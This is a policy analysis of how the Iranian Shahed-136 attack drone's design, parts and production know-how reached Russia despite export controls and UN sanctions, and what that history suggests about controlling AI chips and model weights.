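# What the spread of Iranian drone designs to Russia and North Korea implies for controlling AI

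## The Shahed drone, the rules meant to contain it, and the AI question

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. Russia began launching it at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022 and later began producing it under the name Geran-2 at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan. Russian engineers have since redesigned it, and Russia has let North Koreans take part in the work. All three countries are under heavy sanctions.

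The history bears on AI because governments now use many of the same legal instruments to keep advanced AI chips, and lately some AI models, away from rivals. One reading is that if so many sanctions could not hold back a cheap drone, they are unlikely to hold back software. Another is that the outcome depends on when and where controls are applied. On this second reading, controls on the drone came late and covered goods with many sellers, and an early control can still work if it targets a bottleneck, a step in production with so few suppliers that controlling them limits everyone downstream.

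### The drone

The Shahed-136 is 3.5 metres long, with triangular wings 2.5 metres across. A disposable rocket booster launches it from a rail or the back of a truck and then drops away. A small piston engine drives a propeller at the tail, so loudly that Ukrainians call the drones flying mopeds. It cruises at about 180 km/h. The crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and satellite navigation guides the drone there. Nobody can pilot it remotely, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's guide *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*. That holds for the basic model, but some of these drones have hit moving ships. The British ambassador to the UN, Woodward (2023), pointed out in *Letter dated 18 May 2023 from the Permanent Representative* that this requires either a seeker or a human operator with a live sensor feed.

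OSMP gives the Shahed a range of at least 2,000 km and a 50 kg warhead, while Woodward gives it a range of up to 2,500 km and a warhead of about 40 kg. Estimates of its price run from $20,000 to $50,000. *The Larger Geopolitical Shift Behind Iran's Drone Sales to Russia* (Feldstein, 2022) puts the price of Russia's Kalibr cruise missile at $1 million, and a British air-to-air missile that the Royal Air Force reportedly used against Shaheds costs an estimated $225,000. A defender can therefore spend more on shooting down a Shahed than the drone costs, even though it is slow, noisy and lightly armed.

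Drones in the Shahed family were in use well before the war in Ukraine. The smaller Shahed-131 took part in the September 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq and Khurais oil facilities, which was widely attributed to Iran. Observers first saw the Shahed-136 in Yemen in September 2020. The Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni armed movement, unveiled it as their own "Wa'id" in March 2021, and Iran flew several together in an exercise that December. Gulf shipping also came under long-range attack. By the time Russia became a customer, the Shahed-136 had been publicly known for two years and had already reached a group under a UN arms embargo.

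### Design, parts and know-how

A weapon can spread through transfers of its design, its parts and the know-how to produce it. The design consists of drawings, dimensions, software and specifications. It can be sent as a file, and a capable engineer can also recover much of it from a captured or purchased example. The Shahed-136's own engine appears to be a copy of a German one, the Limbach 550E. Somebody has to keep buying parts, such as engines, antennas and microchips, for as long as the factory runs. Know-how is the practical production knowledge that people carry and documents only partly record. Iran reportedly sent trainers and advisers to Crimea in 2022 to fix mechanical problems and help with launches, although Russia already had the finished drones.

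Export law makes nearly the same distinction. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among missile-producing states. Its control list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), defines "technology" as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. That information may be "technical data" (blueprints, formulae, algorithms, manuals) or "technical assistance" (instruction, skills, training, working knowledge).

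The AI counterparts are reasonably clear. The design corresponds to algorithms and model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. The parts correspond to AI chips, the processors built to train or run large models, and the know-how corresponds to research and engineering skill.

The comparison between drone designs and AI models is inexact in one important way. Someone with a drone's blueprint still needs a factory, but model weights are closer to a finished product, since anyone with a copy and enough chips can have a working system the same day. Yet the weights alone are not enough to learn how to train the next model. Someone who steals them has something like an endlessly reusable stock of this year's drones without the design office, so weights and training methods are worth distinguishing even though both count as "design".

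### How export controls work

An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending listed items, software or knowledge to a foreign country or person. The exporter checks the product against the list and, if it matches an entry, applies for a licence, which the government grants, refuses or grants with conditions.

Many entries set a performance threshold, such as a range, speed or precision. Thresholds spare ordinary trade, but sellers can design products to fall just below them. In November 2022 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with a chip-to-chip connection slow enough to stay under the first US limit. Other entries depend on purpose, which makes them hard to apply to dual-use items, products with both civilian and military uses. EU law, for example, covers aircraft "specially designed or modified for military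 use". According to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report produced with the field investigators of Conflict Armament Research, many drones do not meet that description until someone fits the explosive, often just before launch.

Catch-all rules fill some of the gaps. They require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that it is going to a weapons programme or another forbidden use. The rules depend on that knowledge, and the distributor who receives a suspicious order often lacks information that the manufacturer has and that would expose it. Hayes gives a British example. The UK bars exports of a category of aircraft parts to Iran but to no other country, so companies that never sell to Iran often do not record which of their products fall in it. A later buyer cannot see the classification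 and can plausibly deny having known of it. This is one way that diversion happens, meaning that a legally sold item is rerouted to a forbidden buyer, usually through intermediaries in third countries.

The US foreign direct product rule reaches further. It requires a US licence for specified products made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment, even when they are shipped between two other countries. The US applied the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020, and to Russia and advanced computing chips for China in 2022. Its force depends on how much of the world's production uses American tools, which is practically all of it for the most advanced chips but very little for fibreglass wings and small piston engines.

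Controls also cover intangible transfers, such as emailed files, downloads and training courses. US law even covers disclosing controlled technical details to a foreign colleague inside the United States. Intangible transfers are the hardest to police because customs officers have nothing to inspect. The missile regime does not control technology "in the public domain", which it defines as technology available without restrictions on its further spread, and US rules similarly exempt most published technology and software. These exemptions are meant to protect science and ordinary commerce, but they also mean that publishing something can remove it from control altogether. This matters for open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone may download.

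### Why the strictest missile rules miss the Shahed

The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from April 1987 and has 35 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. It is a voluntary political understanding and is not legally binding. Russia joined in 1995. China has not joined, though it has said it would restrict missile exports in line with the regime. Iran and North Korea are not members either.

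The regime sorts complete drones by two numbers.

| | Range | Payload | Treatment of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | at least 300 km | at least 500 kg | strong presumption of denial |
| Category II | at least 300 km | under 500 kg | case by case, with more discretion |
| Shahed-136 | 2,000 km or more | 40–50 kg | falls in Category II |

A drone must meet both thresholds to fall into Category I. The Shahed-136 has almost seven times the threshold range but only a tenth of the threshold payload. Governments must also consider whether an operator could trade range for payload by loading less fuel and more explosive, but this does not bring the Shahed into Category I. Russia has developed a 90 kg warhead for the drone, which requires a smaller fuel tank and considerably shortens its range, yet 90 kg is still less than a fifth of the payload threshold.

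The 500 kg threshold was set with nuclear weapons in mind. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, written when he was a US assistant secretary of state, explains that the two figures together define a nuclear-capable system for the regime's purposes. Lighter long-range systems went into the weaker category because they could still deliver chemical or biological weapons, which, as the handbook chapter *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* notes, have no comparable minimum weight. Neither rationale accounts for price or quantity. For the price of one Kalibr, a buyer could get fifty Shaheds carrying a total of 2,500 kg of warheads at the low price estimate, or twenty carrying 1,000 kg at the high estimate. The regime still assesses each drone separately, as a Category II item. Per-chip limits in AI have a similar weakness, since a buyer can connect many weaker chips, with some loss of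 efficiency.

Category II still restricts exports, but its practical effect can be slight. Such items can move across Europe without a licence or under open licences, and few of the components that investigators found in Shahed-136 wreckage meet the regime's thresholds. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

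### The UN rules on Iran and North Korea

For a time, UN law gave the missile regime's control list the legal force it otherwise lacks. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, and its Annex B required the Council's advance approval for any transfer of items on that list to or from Iran. The requirement applied regardless of an item's category, so a drone with a range of 300 km was covered. On that basis, Woodward argued that Iran had broken the resolution by sending attack drones to Russia, which Britain estimated at more than 400 by May 2023.

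Iran rejected both the evidence and the legal case against it. In letters quoted in the Arms Control Association's *States Urge UN Investigation of Iran Drone Sales*, it maintained that the resolution covered only items that could contribute to nuclear delivery systems, and that it had never made or supplied any. The resolution's text does not fit this reading well. It covers everything on the list, plus any other items that a state judges could contribute to such systems, so the nuclear test applies only to unlisted items. However, the annex does show that its drafters were mainly concerned with help given to Iran, since its separate clause on training and technical assistance deals only with that. The resolution covers help that Iran gives to others only through the word "technology" in the clause on listed items.

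All these limits had expiry dates.

| Period | UN rule on drone exports from Iran |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to October 2020 | general restriction on arms exports, plus advance approval for items on the missile list |
| October 2020 to 18 October 2023 | advance approval for items on the missile list only |
| 18 October 2023 to late September 2025 | none |
| Since late September 2025 | ban on arms exports restored; Russia and China deny that it is valid |

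So Russia's first purchases fell in the second period. Davenport (2023), in *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire*, judged that the restrictions had probably slowed Iran's missile and drone exports without stopping them. Davenport also noted that after the restrictions lapsed, Russia could buy both without violating UN rules. The United States, the EU and Britain kept their own sanctions.

The resolution also contained a "snapback" procedure, which could restore the earlier sanctions and which no permanent member could veto. France, Germany and Britain used it in August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal, and the earlier sanctions returned on 27–28 September. The law firm HFW's list of the restored measures includes resolution 1747 of 2007, which banned Iranian arms exports. Russia calls the snapback illegal. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel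 in contentious session* (2026) reported that Russia told the Council resolution 2231 had in any case expired on 18 October 2025.

The restored sanctions were supposed to come with a panel of independent experts to report violations. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel never sat because the Council must agree on its members by consensus. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. According to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the US delegate said the two countries wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings, while Russia's ambassador said the proposal had no legal basis.

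North Korea's case is legally simpler. Resolution 1718, which Russia voted for in 2006, set up sanctions that have no expiry date. They include an arms embargo that extends to dual-use items on the missile and nuclear control lists. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring the sanctions, and the panel's mandate expired on 30 April. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The team publishes reports but lacks the standing of a UN body in which Russia and China have a say. The embargo still binds every UN member, including Russia.

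### What would make the drone a precedent

Controls on the Shahed failed in the sense that they did not prevent its production, as the number of drones over Ukraine makes obvious. That number does not show whether the controls delayed production, made it more expensive or made the drone worse. The same distinction applies to AI, where a delay of a year or two may be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how fast the field moves and what the other side does with the time.

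The drone history is a good precedent for AI so far as the same causes are at work. It should carry over if AI developers under controls can do what they need with products just below the thresholds, find substitute suppliers or replace imports with domestic parts and skills, use middlemen to disguise the buyer, and learn from experienced people what the files leave out. It also matters whether a state with the technology wants to share it. Iran chose to sell the Shahed design to Russia, which resembles a developer's decision to release a model. The closer match to chip controls is the two countries' hunt for engines and electronics that Western governments were trying to keep from them.

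The Shahed is a poor precedent where those causes are missing, and it can mislead in either direction. Only a handful of firms make advanced AI chips, using equipment that almost nobody else can build, which would make AI easier to control than a drone with a copied piston engine. But AI would be harder to control in other ways. A drone factory must keep importing parts to replace the drones used up in each launch, while a smuggled AI chip works for years and leaked weights can be copied without limit.

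## Iran's sale of drone production to Russia

Iran sold Russia finished drones in the summer of 2022 and, a few months later, the means to build them. Two leaks document the second sale in detail. In August 2023 The Washington Post described factory blueprints, personnel records and planning papers leaked by someone who worked on the Russian drone project at Alabuga and opposed the war (reprinted in the Press Herald). In February 2024 hackers calling themselves Prana Network released files from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian company that brokered the deal. *Airborne Axis* (2025), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses security data, reconstructs the negotiations from those files.

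Specialists at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that researches weapons proliferation, thought the Alabuga papers looked authentic. C4ADS does not vouch for the Sahara Thunder files and could not establish who was behind the hack. However, US officials confirmed the contract's details to The Wall Street Journal, according to Ukrinform's *Russia plans to produce 6,000 Shaheds annually at Tatarstan plant*. The Kremlin has dismissed reports of Iranian help with drones.

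### The first deliveries and the contract

The first shipment of Iranian drones reached Russia in mid-August 2022, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck near Kupiansk on 13 September. The drone was made in Iran but already bore the Russian name Geran-2. In November Iran acknowledged supplying drones but maintained that it had done so only before the war.

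From 5 to 14 November 2022, engineers from Alabuga toured Iranian drone factories and reached an initial agreement with Sahara Thunder. Alabuga was to make 2,400 Shahed-136s a year, or 6,000 within two and a half years. Russian parts and skills were to replace Iranian ones in at least 90% of production. The total price was 108.5 billion roubles, or about $1.75 billion.

Defense One (2024) reported from the same files that Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone and agreed to $193,000 each for an order of 6,000. An order of 2,000 would have cost $290,000 per drone. At the agreed price, 6,000 kits come to about $1.16 billion. WikIran, a site that published the leaked files, attributes the remaining $590 million or so to Iran's help in setting up the factory, shipping, supervision and other services. Defense One says the unit price covered licensing as well as components, so Russia probably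 spent more than a third of the money on things other than parts.

Iran insisted on dollars or gold because the rouble was volatile. A form dated 16 March 2023 records almost 1.8 tonnes of gold, worth $104 million. Other payments were made in Emirati dirhams through a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, which banked with the Dubai branch of Iran's Bank Melli. Sanctions made these arrangements necessary and may also have strengthened Iran's bargaining position, since few other countries would sell Russia such weapons.

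### What Iran supplied besides drawings

The contract covered blueprints and source code for the drone's main systems, including the engine, avionics, booster rocket and warhead. It also provided for 300,000 hours of training in Iran and another 300,000 at Alabuga, about 300 years of full-time work in total. Iran was to provide the first warheads, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that Alabuga already wanted deadlier warheads, and far more of them, than it had ordered. In 2023 Sahara Thunder added tools, equipment and $27 million worth of stainless steel.

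By the end of that spring, about 200 Alabuga employees and 100 students had trained at Iranian plants. The delegations included project managers, engineers and manual labourers. Alabuga also sent Central Asian workers from low-level jobs, because they spoke a language close to Farsi and could interpret while they learned to assemble drones. Alabuga's engineers drew up more than 120 questions for the Iranians, on matters from the warhead to how Iran had achieved mass production. Their most important request was for a sample engine, preferably two, so they could take one apart and test the other.

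Alabuga depended heavily on this help in the early months. About a quarter of the drones from Iran arrived damaged, and the Russian team lacked the expertise and spare parts to repair them. In February 2023 managers reported a delay of 37 days, partly because Iran had not handed over some of the technical documentation. The Washington Post's source suspected that Iran had never had a complete set. Technicians suggested reverse-engineering a drone that the Russian Defence Ministry already held, but their managers refused for fear of looking incompetent. So even a paying customer with the seller's full cooperation did not get the whole design on paper. The training presumably filled some of the gaps, though nobody can say how much longer the work would have taken without it.

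### From kits to local manufacture

Alabuga planned to produce the drones in three stages. Workers would first reassemble drones that Iran delivered in pieces. They would then build the airframes, the hollow bodies of the drones, and fit Iranian engines and electronics into them. Finally, they would produce more than 4,000 drones with little Iranian help, finishing by September 2025. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a satellite study, gives 600 drones for the first stage and about 1,300 for the second. The delivery schedule that WikIran published starts at 100 drones a month for three months, then rises to 211 a month.

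CSIS's images of the factory site show two halls of 38,000 square metres each, begun for another project and complete on the outside by April 2022. Paving and truck deliveries began there in August 2022, the month of the first Iranian shipment and three months before the production agreement, so Russia may have been preparing the factory before it had a contract. An Iranian delegation that visited on 5 January 2023 saw what The Wall Street Journal called an "empty site", although the halls were already standing (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023). Staff unpacked the first drones in a nearly empty warehouse and tried to reassemble them on the floor, then bought tables and staged photographs of an assembly line for the Defence Ministry.

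By July 2023 Iran had delivered 600 complete drones, and Alabuga had assembled 300 more using its own airframes. Alabuga appears to have reached 6,000 drones about a year early, although the Institute's specialists, working from the plant's own documents, had thought it unlikely to do so on time. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) estimated that the plant had supplied about 4,500 drones by late April 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of August.

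Albright and his co-authors reached that estimate indirectly. They started with Ukraine's count of Shaheds launched by Russia, subtracted about 1,100 launched before Alabuga began deliveries, and assumed that Alabuga had supplied the rest. This leaves out a second Russian factory, at Izhevsk, whose drones Ukrainian observers may well have counted as Shaheds. Izhevsk reportedly made 2,000 in all of 2024. Subtracting all 2,000 still leaves about 4,400 from Alabuga by August, when its plan called for roughly 3,100. Alabuga was ahead of schedule either way, though perhaps by less than a year.

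Russia built 6,000 drones without reaching 90% localisation. Most of the electronics in the navigation and anti-jamming units still came from abroad, so Russia had learned to build the drone well before it could do without foreign suppliers.

### The second factory, at Izhevsk

The Izhevsk Electromechanical Plant Kupol, a subsidiary of the state-owned arms maker Almaz-Antey, began producing its own version of the Iranian drone in 2023. Its drones carry the Cyrillic letter К and are also called Garpiya. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*, citing documents obtained by Reuters, reports a contract to build more than 6,000 in 2025, three times the previous year's output, with engines from China.

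CSIS finds that drones from the Izhevsk plant are better made than those from Alabuga, which are more improvised. It cannot tell whether the two plants compete or cooperate. The plants have solved some problems the same way and others differently.

C4ADS treats the series letters found on drone wreckage as marking successive generations, and takes the many changes in the К series as a sign of increasing localisation. If the К-series drones came from the second factory, in Izhevsk, as CSIS concludes, the changes are weaker evidence about Alabuga. They still show that a Russian manufacturer outside the leaked contract could build the drone and replace Iranian parts within about a year of the first delivery. From then on, cutting off Iranian shipments to Alabuga would probably not have ended Russian production.

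### The workforce at Alabuga

Alabuga planned to employ 810 people on each of three daily shifts and struggled to find specialists. It paid some key workers ten times the median Russian salary. According to The Washington Post's source, it also seized passports to keep people from leaving.

The factory recruited young people for simpler work. Students at the local polytechnic had to work there as part of their course, and advertisements invited women aged 16 to 22 to move there for wages starting at $550 a month. A programme called Alabuga Start recruited foreigners, and CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* notes that African labourers were used. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that recruiters did not tell candidates they might be making attack drones. If recruiters mentioned drone work at all, they described a reconnaissance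 model that was advertised for civilian use and built in the same building as the attack drones.

Assembly at this level evidently required few skilled workers. A small group had to learn the process from the Iranians and break it into tasks that teenagers could perform. By early 2026, CSIS analysts using satellite images had counted enough finished housing near the factory for about 20,000 people, some of it possibly meant for North Koreans.

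### Output to late 2026

Russia does not publish its drone output, so outsiders estimate it from launches, satellite images and intelligence. The launch figures come from the Ukrainian Air Force's daily counts. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* tracks these counts through 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) separates strike drones from decoys. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) covers the night attacks of November 2026. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* reports production estimates from Ukrainian military intelligence.

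| Period | Drones per month | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2023 | 256 | Alabuga's output, inferred from launches | Albright and colleagues |
| January to August 2024 | 444 | Alabuga's output, inferred from launches | Albright and colleagues |
| From May 2025 | about 5,000 | launches | CSIS |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | launches, including 3,065 strike drones | Anokhin |
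| Early 2026 | more than 5,500 | reported output at Alabuga | CSIS |
| October 2026 | about 10,000 | all Russian output, including decoys | NV |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | launches in night attacks | Owl Insight |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from decoys, cheap plywood and foam lookalikes that draw Ukrainian fire away from the armed drones. Of the 10,000 drones a month in the October estimate, about 4,000 are jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 are ordinary Geran-2s; the rest are mostly decoys and reconnaissance models. Comparing that total with the 2024 figure of 444 therefore exaggerates the growth in striking power. A comparison of armed drones alone still gives a roughly thirteenfold increase in two years.

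Other production estimates also differ. A Ukrainian-language report from the same day in October, BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі понад 3000 бензинових*, puts the capacity of Alabuga alone at more than 3,000 piston-engined drones a month and more than 3,500 jet drones. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* gives 3,000 for the jet drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*, describes leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, on a carbon-fibre plant that could add 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029, a rise of 78%. That implies a starting point of about 3,000 a month, half the Ukrainian estimate for attack drones, though the documents may measure the rise from an earlier year.

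The gap between October's estimated output and November's launches could reflect stockpiling, daytime attacks or an estimate that is too high. Ukrainian intelligence put the reserve of Gerans at about 6,200. Ukraine has a reason to stress the threat when it asks allies for air defences, so its launch counts, published daily, are a safer guide to the trend than its production estimates.

Satellite images show where Russia is investing but are a poor measure of output. The floor area of the main assembly halls grew by just over half between 2023 and late 2024, to about 118,000 square metres. That fits the plan reported by The Moscow Times (2023) to expand beyond 100,000 square metres as the Iranian deal progressed. Monthly launches, decoys included, grew far faster, from an average of 444 between January and August 2024 to about 5,000 from May 2025. Construction has continued. Zoria's *Russia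 built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026) reports on images from September 2026. NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* describes about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops under construction.

Analysts also disagree about why launches stopped climbing in 2025. CSIS interprets the plateau as a sign that production and use had matured and reached a steady pace. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, sees a steady decline from August 2025 and attributes it to Ukrainian strikes on factories and suppliers. Launch counts cannot show which explanation is right, because Russia may have been saving drones or switching its production lines to jet models.

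### What a drone costs

Russian-made Shaheds are often reported to cost far less than imported ones, but most of the saving probably came from no longer paying Iran's mark-up. UNITED24 Media reports a fall from more than $370,000 per drone in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025. CNN obtained the 2025 figure from Ukrainian military intelligence. *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025) gives $200,000 for an imported drone and $35,000 for a Russian one. Both comparisons are between a price and a production cost, because the 2022 figures were what Iran asked or charged, including licence fees and profit. Iran says its own production cost was $30,000 to $50,000, so Russia's may be no lower.

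The drone's production cost remains uncertain. An Israeli missile expert put it at $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, while a British analyst who had examined a captured drone's components estimated about $80,000. The $35,000 figure that many writers now repeat comes from a CSIS cost study, which chose it as the midpoint between the lowest estimate and the often-cited $50,000.

CSIS then divided that figure by the share of drones that reached a target, about one in ten between September 2022 and December 2024, and got $350,000 per target struck. Russia's most cost-effective missile on this measure, the Kh-22 cruise missile, came to about $1 million. The drone's advantage depends heavily on local manufacture. At the contract price of $193,000 per drone, the same calculation gives $1.9 million per target, more than the missile. At $70,000 per drone it gives $700,000, which is less than the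 missile but twice CSIS's result. The ability to make the drone cheaply, which Russia bought from Iran, was therefore worth far more to it than the first few thousand drones.

### How many get through

Albright and colleagues found that about 14% of Shaheds got past Ukrainian defences between April 2023 and August 2024, somewhat more than the CSIS study found. The monthly figure ranged from 3% to 23%. Estimates differ partly because they count different things. A drone that Ukraine fails to shoot down may still crash or miss, and decoys lower the apparent success rate of the armed drones flying with them.

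Ukraine's interception rate has since gone up and down without a clear trend. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine stopped 98% of long-range drones in February 2025 but as few as 80% in October. By the following summer it was again stopping 93% to 96% in the largest attacks. The foundation reports that 571 drones got through in June 2026 and that Russia hit 485 objects. In November, by Owl Insight's count, Ukraine downed about 82% of the drones and missed more than 1,100. Jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept, made up 44% of the launches that month.

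For Russia, the number of drones launched has mattered more than the share that get through. In an average month of 2024, it launched 444 drones and 14 per cent of them, about 60, got through. In June 2026, nearly ten times as many got through, even though Ukraine intercepted a larger share.

### Why it went quickly

| Date | Step | Months since first delivery |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | first Iranian drones arrive | 0 |
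| November 2022 | initial production agreement | 3 |
| April 2023 | Alabuga begins supplying the army | 8 |
| July 2023 | about 300 drones built with Alabuga's own airframes | 11 |
| August 2024 | more than 6,000 supplied, by the launch-based estimate | 24 |
| May 2025 | launches reach about 5,000 a month, decoys included | 33 |

The most obvious reason for the speed is that Iran wanted to teach Russia how to make the drones. McAuliffe, a former CIA assistant director for weapons and counter-proliferation, stresses in *Russia's drone pipeline* that Iran was short of cash after years of sanctions and stood to earn $1 billion to $1.75 billion. The contract also gave Iran good reason to want the factory to succeed, because Russia owed a final payment of $500 million once Alabuga had made 6,000 drones.

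Russia already had much of what a drone factory needs. It had production halls, a nearby technical college, and Russian and Belarusian firms that could promptly supply most of the airframe materials. Other Russian companies took over the warheads and anti-jamming units. Albright and colleagues consider this, along with purchases from China, an important reason for the faster output. The notable gap was engines, because Russia had no industry capable of making small ones. A buyer without this industrial base could have taken much longer, even with the same drawings and training.

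Money and the war also helped Alabuga expand production. Three-quarters of the first instalment of 48 billion roubles (about $780 million) went to Iran in advance, and the rest went into buildings. The army was running short of precision missiles and could use every drone the plant delivered, so Alabuga did not have to worry about finding a buyer. We cannot separate these causes in this case, because all of them were present at once.

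The US Treasury sanctioned the two contracting companies after most of this had happened. It sanctioned Sahara Thunder on 25 April 2024, when Alabuga had already supplied some 4,500 drones, and Alabuga's management company in January 2025, after the original order was complete. Sahara Thunder changed its name and was in liquidation by April 2025.

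## Export controls on the drone's engine and electronics

Besides sanctioning the two contracting companies, Western governments tried to control what the factories still had to buy abroad, mainly a small piston engine and a few hundred electronic parts for each drone. Iran had been evading controls on the engine since about 2005. Most of the electronics were ordinary commercial goods, and before 2022 few governments thought them worth controlling.

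### How Iran copied a German engine

The Shahed-136's engine derives from the L550E, designed by Limbach Flugmotoren, a small German company founded in 1963. *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-profit that researches weapons proliferation, uses company registers, archived websites, leaked US diplomatic cables and sanctions notices to trace the engine's spread.

According to the cables, Iran probably obtained as many as 34 of the engines in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The intermediaries falsified export licence documents and shipped the engines through third countries in the Middle East. US officials believed Iran tried again in 2007 and 2008 through a company in the United Arab Emirates. They suspected the engines were for drones built by HESA, a state-owned Iranian aircraft maker. German authorities reportedly opened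 an investigation into Limbach over the earlier exports.

Thirty-four engines could keep a small fleet of reusable reconnaissance drones flying for years, but they would power only 34 Shaheds. They were more useful as samples to copy. In 2010 Yousef Aboutalebi, an Iranian drone entrepreneur with links to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed to have reverse-engineered foreign drone engines. By March 2011 his company, Mado, was advertising a copy of the L550E under the name MD550. In June 2013 Syrian rebels shot down an Iranian reconnaissance drone that appeared to contain one of these copies.

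Conflict Armament Research's *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (2023) later showed that Mado made the engines in Shahed-136s recovered in Ukraine. The EU, Britain and the United States sanctioned Mado in December 2022, more than eleven years after it started advertising the copy.

Iran showed a triangular-winged attack drone in December 2014, but the type then went unseen in public until 2019. The Wisconsin Project says the reason is unclear, but suggests that a shortage of engines or other parts may have held the drone back, since a useful stock of one-way drones requires mass production. If so, export controls may have delayed Iran by several years. But Iran could also have kept the drone secret or spent the time improving it.

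### Limbach's Chinese owners

In December 2011 the family that owned Limbach sold it to Shuide Chen, a businessman in Germany who came from Xiamen, China. The following year another businessman, Congming Chen, founded Xiamen Limbach to make and sell the engines in China. The sanctions notice from OFAC (2024), the US Treasury's sanctions office, gives the founding date as 20 November 2012. In 2017 Congming Chen's company Fujian Delong bought the German firm outright and kept Shuide Chen as its managing director.

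Mado was also active in China. By September 2013 a drone company called Beijing Micropilot was advertising Mado's engines, and in October Aboutalebi opened a trading company in Hong Kong. The evidence linking these two sets of companies varies considerably in strength.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Iran obtains up to 34 engines, 2005–2006 | leaked US diplomatic cables | probable |
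| Mado advertises a copy by March 2011 | archived company website | documented |
| Limbach changes hands in 2011 and 2017 | German company register | documented |
| Mado's business partner buys engine parts through Hong Kong | US Treasury statement, November 2025 | official allegation |
| Limbach's owners know about the Iranian copies | advertisements for them in China and Iran | inferred |
| Limbach companies supply Mado | timing and overlapping markets | unproven |
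| Xiamen Limbach supplies the Russian plant at Izhevsk | Reuters reporting, US and EU sanctions listings | officially asserted |
| Xiamen Limbach shares the design with makers of Shahed engines | EU sanctions listing | official suspicion |

Mado was advertising its copy nine months before the family sold Limbach, so Iran did not get the design through the Chinese takeover. But the takeover could have helped Iran mass-produce the engine by giving it access to castings, components and production experience. The Wisconsin Project thinks this likely and dates the engine's large-scale spread to some point between 2013 and 2017. It also allows that Mado may instead have built up its own supply chain and sold surplus engines in China through Beijing Micropilot.

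The Treasury has since reported that a Hong Kong company run by Mado's Chinese partner paid more than $450,000 for aluminium castings and spark plug caps. This makes it less likely that Mado is self-sufficient but does not show that Limbach was the supplier.

### The engine's route to Russia

The evidence on Russia is stronger. The engines for the Izhevsk plant's Garpiya drones came from Xiamen Limbach. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the US Treasury's account, describes the Russian company TSK Vektor as the go-between for the plant and its Chinese suppliers. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* uses trade data to estimate that TSK Vektor and another company imported $58.4 million of products between 2022 and 2024. Engines of this type made up roughly 40% of the deliveries.

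The United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach in October 2024 and the EU followed in December. A US State Department spokesman, quoted by ABC News, said the Garpiya was designed and produced in China with Russian firms. China says that it supplies weapons to neither side and that its trade with Russia is normal.

The U.S. sanctions covered only one branch of the business, the Limbach company in Xiamen. When the Wisconsin Project published its findings, neither Congming Chen nor Fujian Delong was under sanctions, and the German company appeared to be operating as before. Fujian Delong had also set up another Limbach company, in Xi'an, shortly before the sanctions.

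Engines of this kind continued to appear. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* describes an Izhevsk drone that landed in Ukraine in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence identified its engine as a Chinese-made MD550, Mado's name for its copy of the L550E. It contained a spark plug that the German company Bosch had made in China in the summer of 2024 and sold there. The engine could have left China before or after the October sanctions, but the plug's date suggests that by then a Chinese factory was making what had begun as an Iranian copy of a German product.

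The Wisconsin Project recommends licensing exports of dual-use goods to newly registered Chinese companies, reviewing foreign takeovers of firms that make such goods, and sanctioning parent and sister companies. Takeover reviews would fill a gap, since a buyer who acquires a whole company gets its know-how without shipping anything. Germany restricts exports of some drone engines to certain countries, as Hayes notes, but such rules don't stop a factory in Xiamen from using the know-how it already has.

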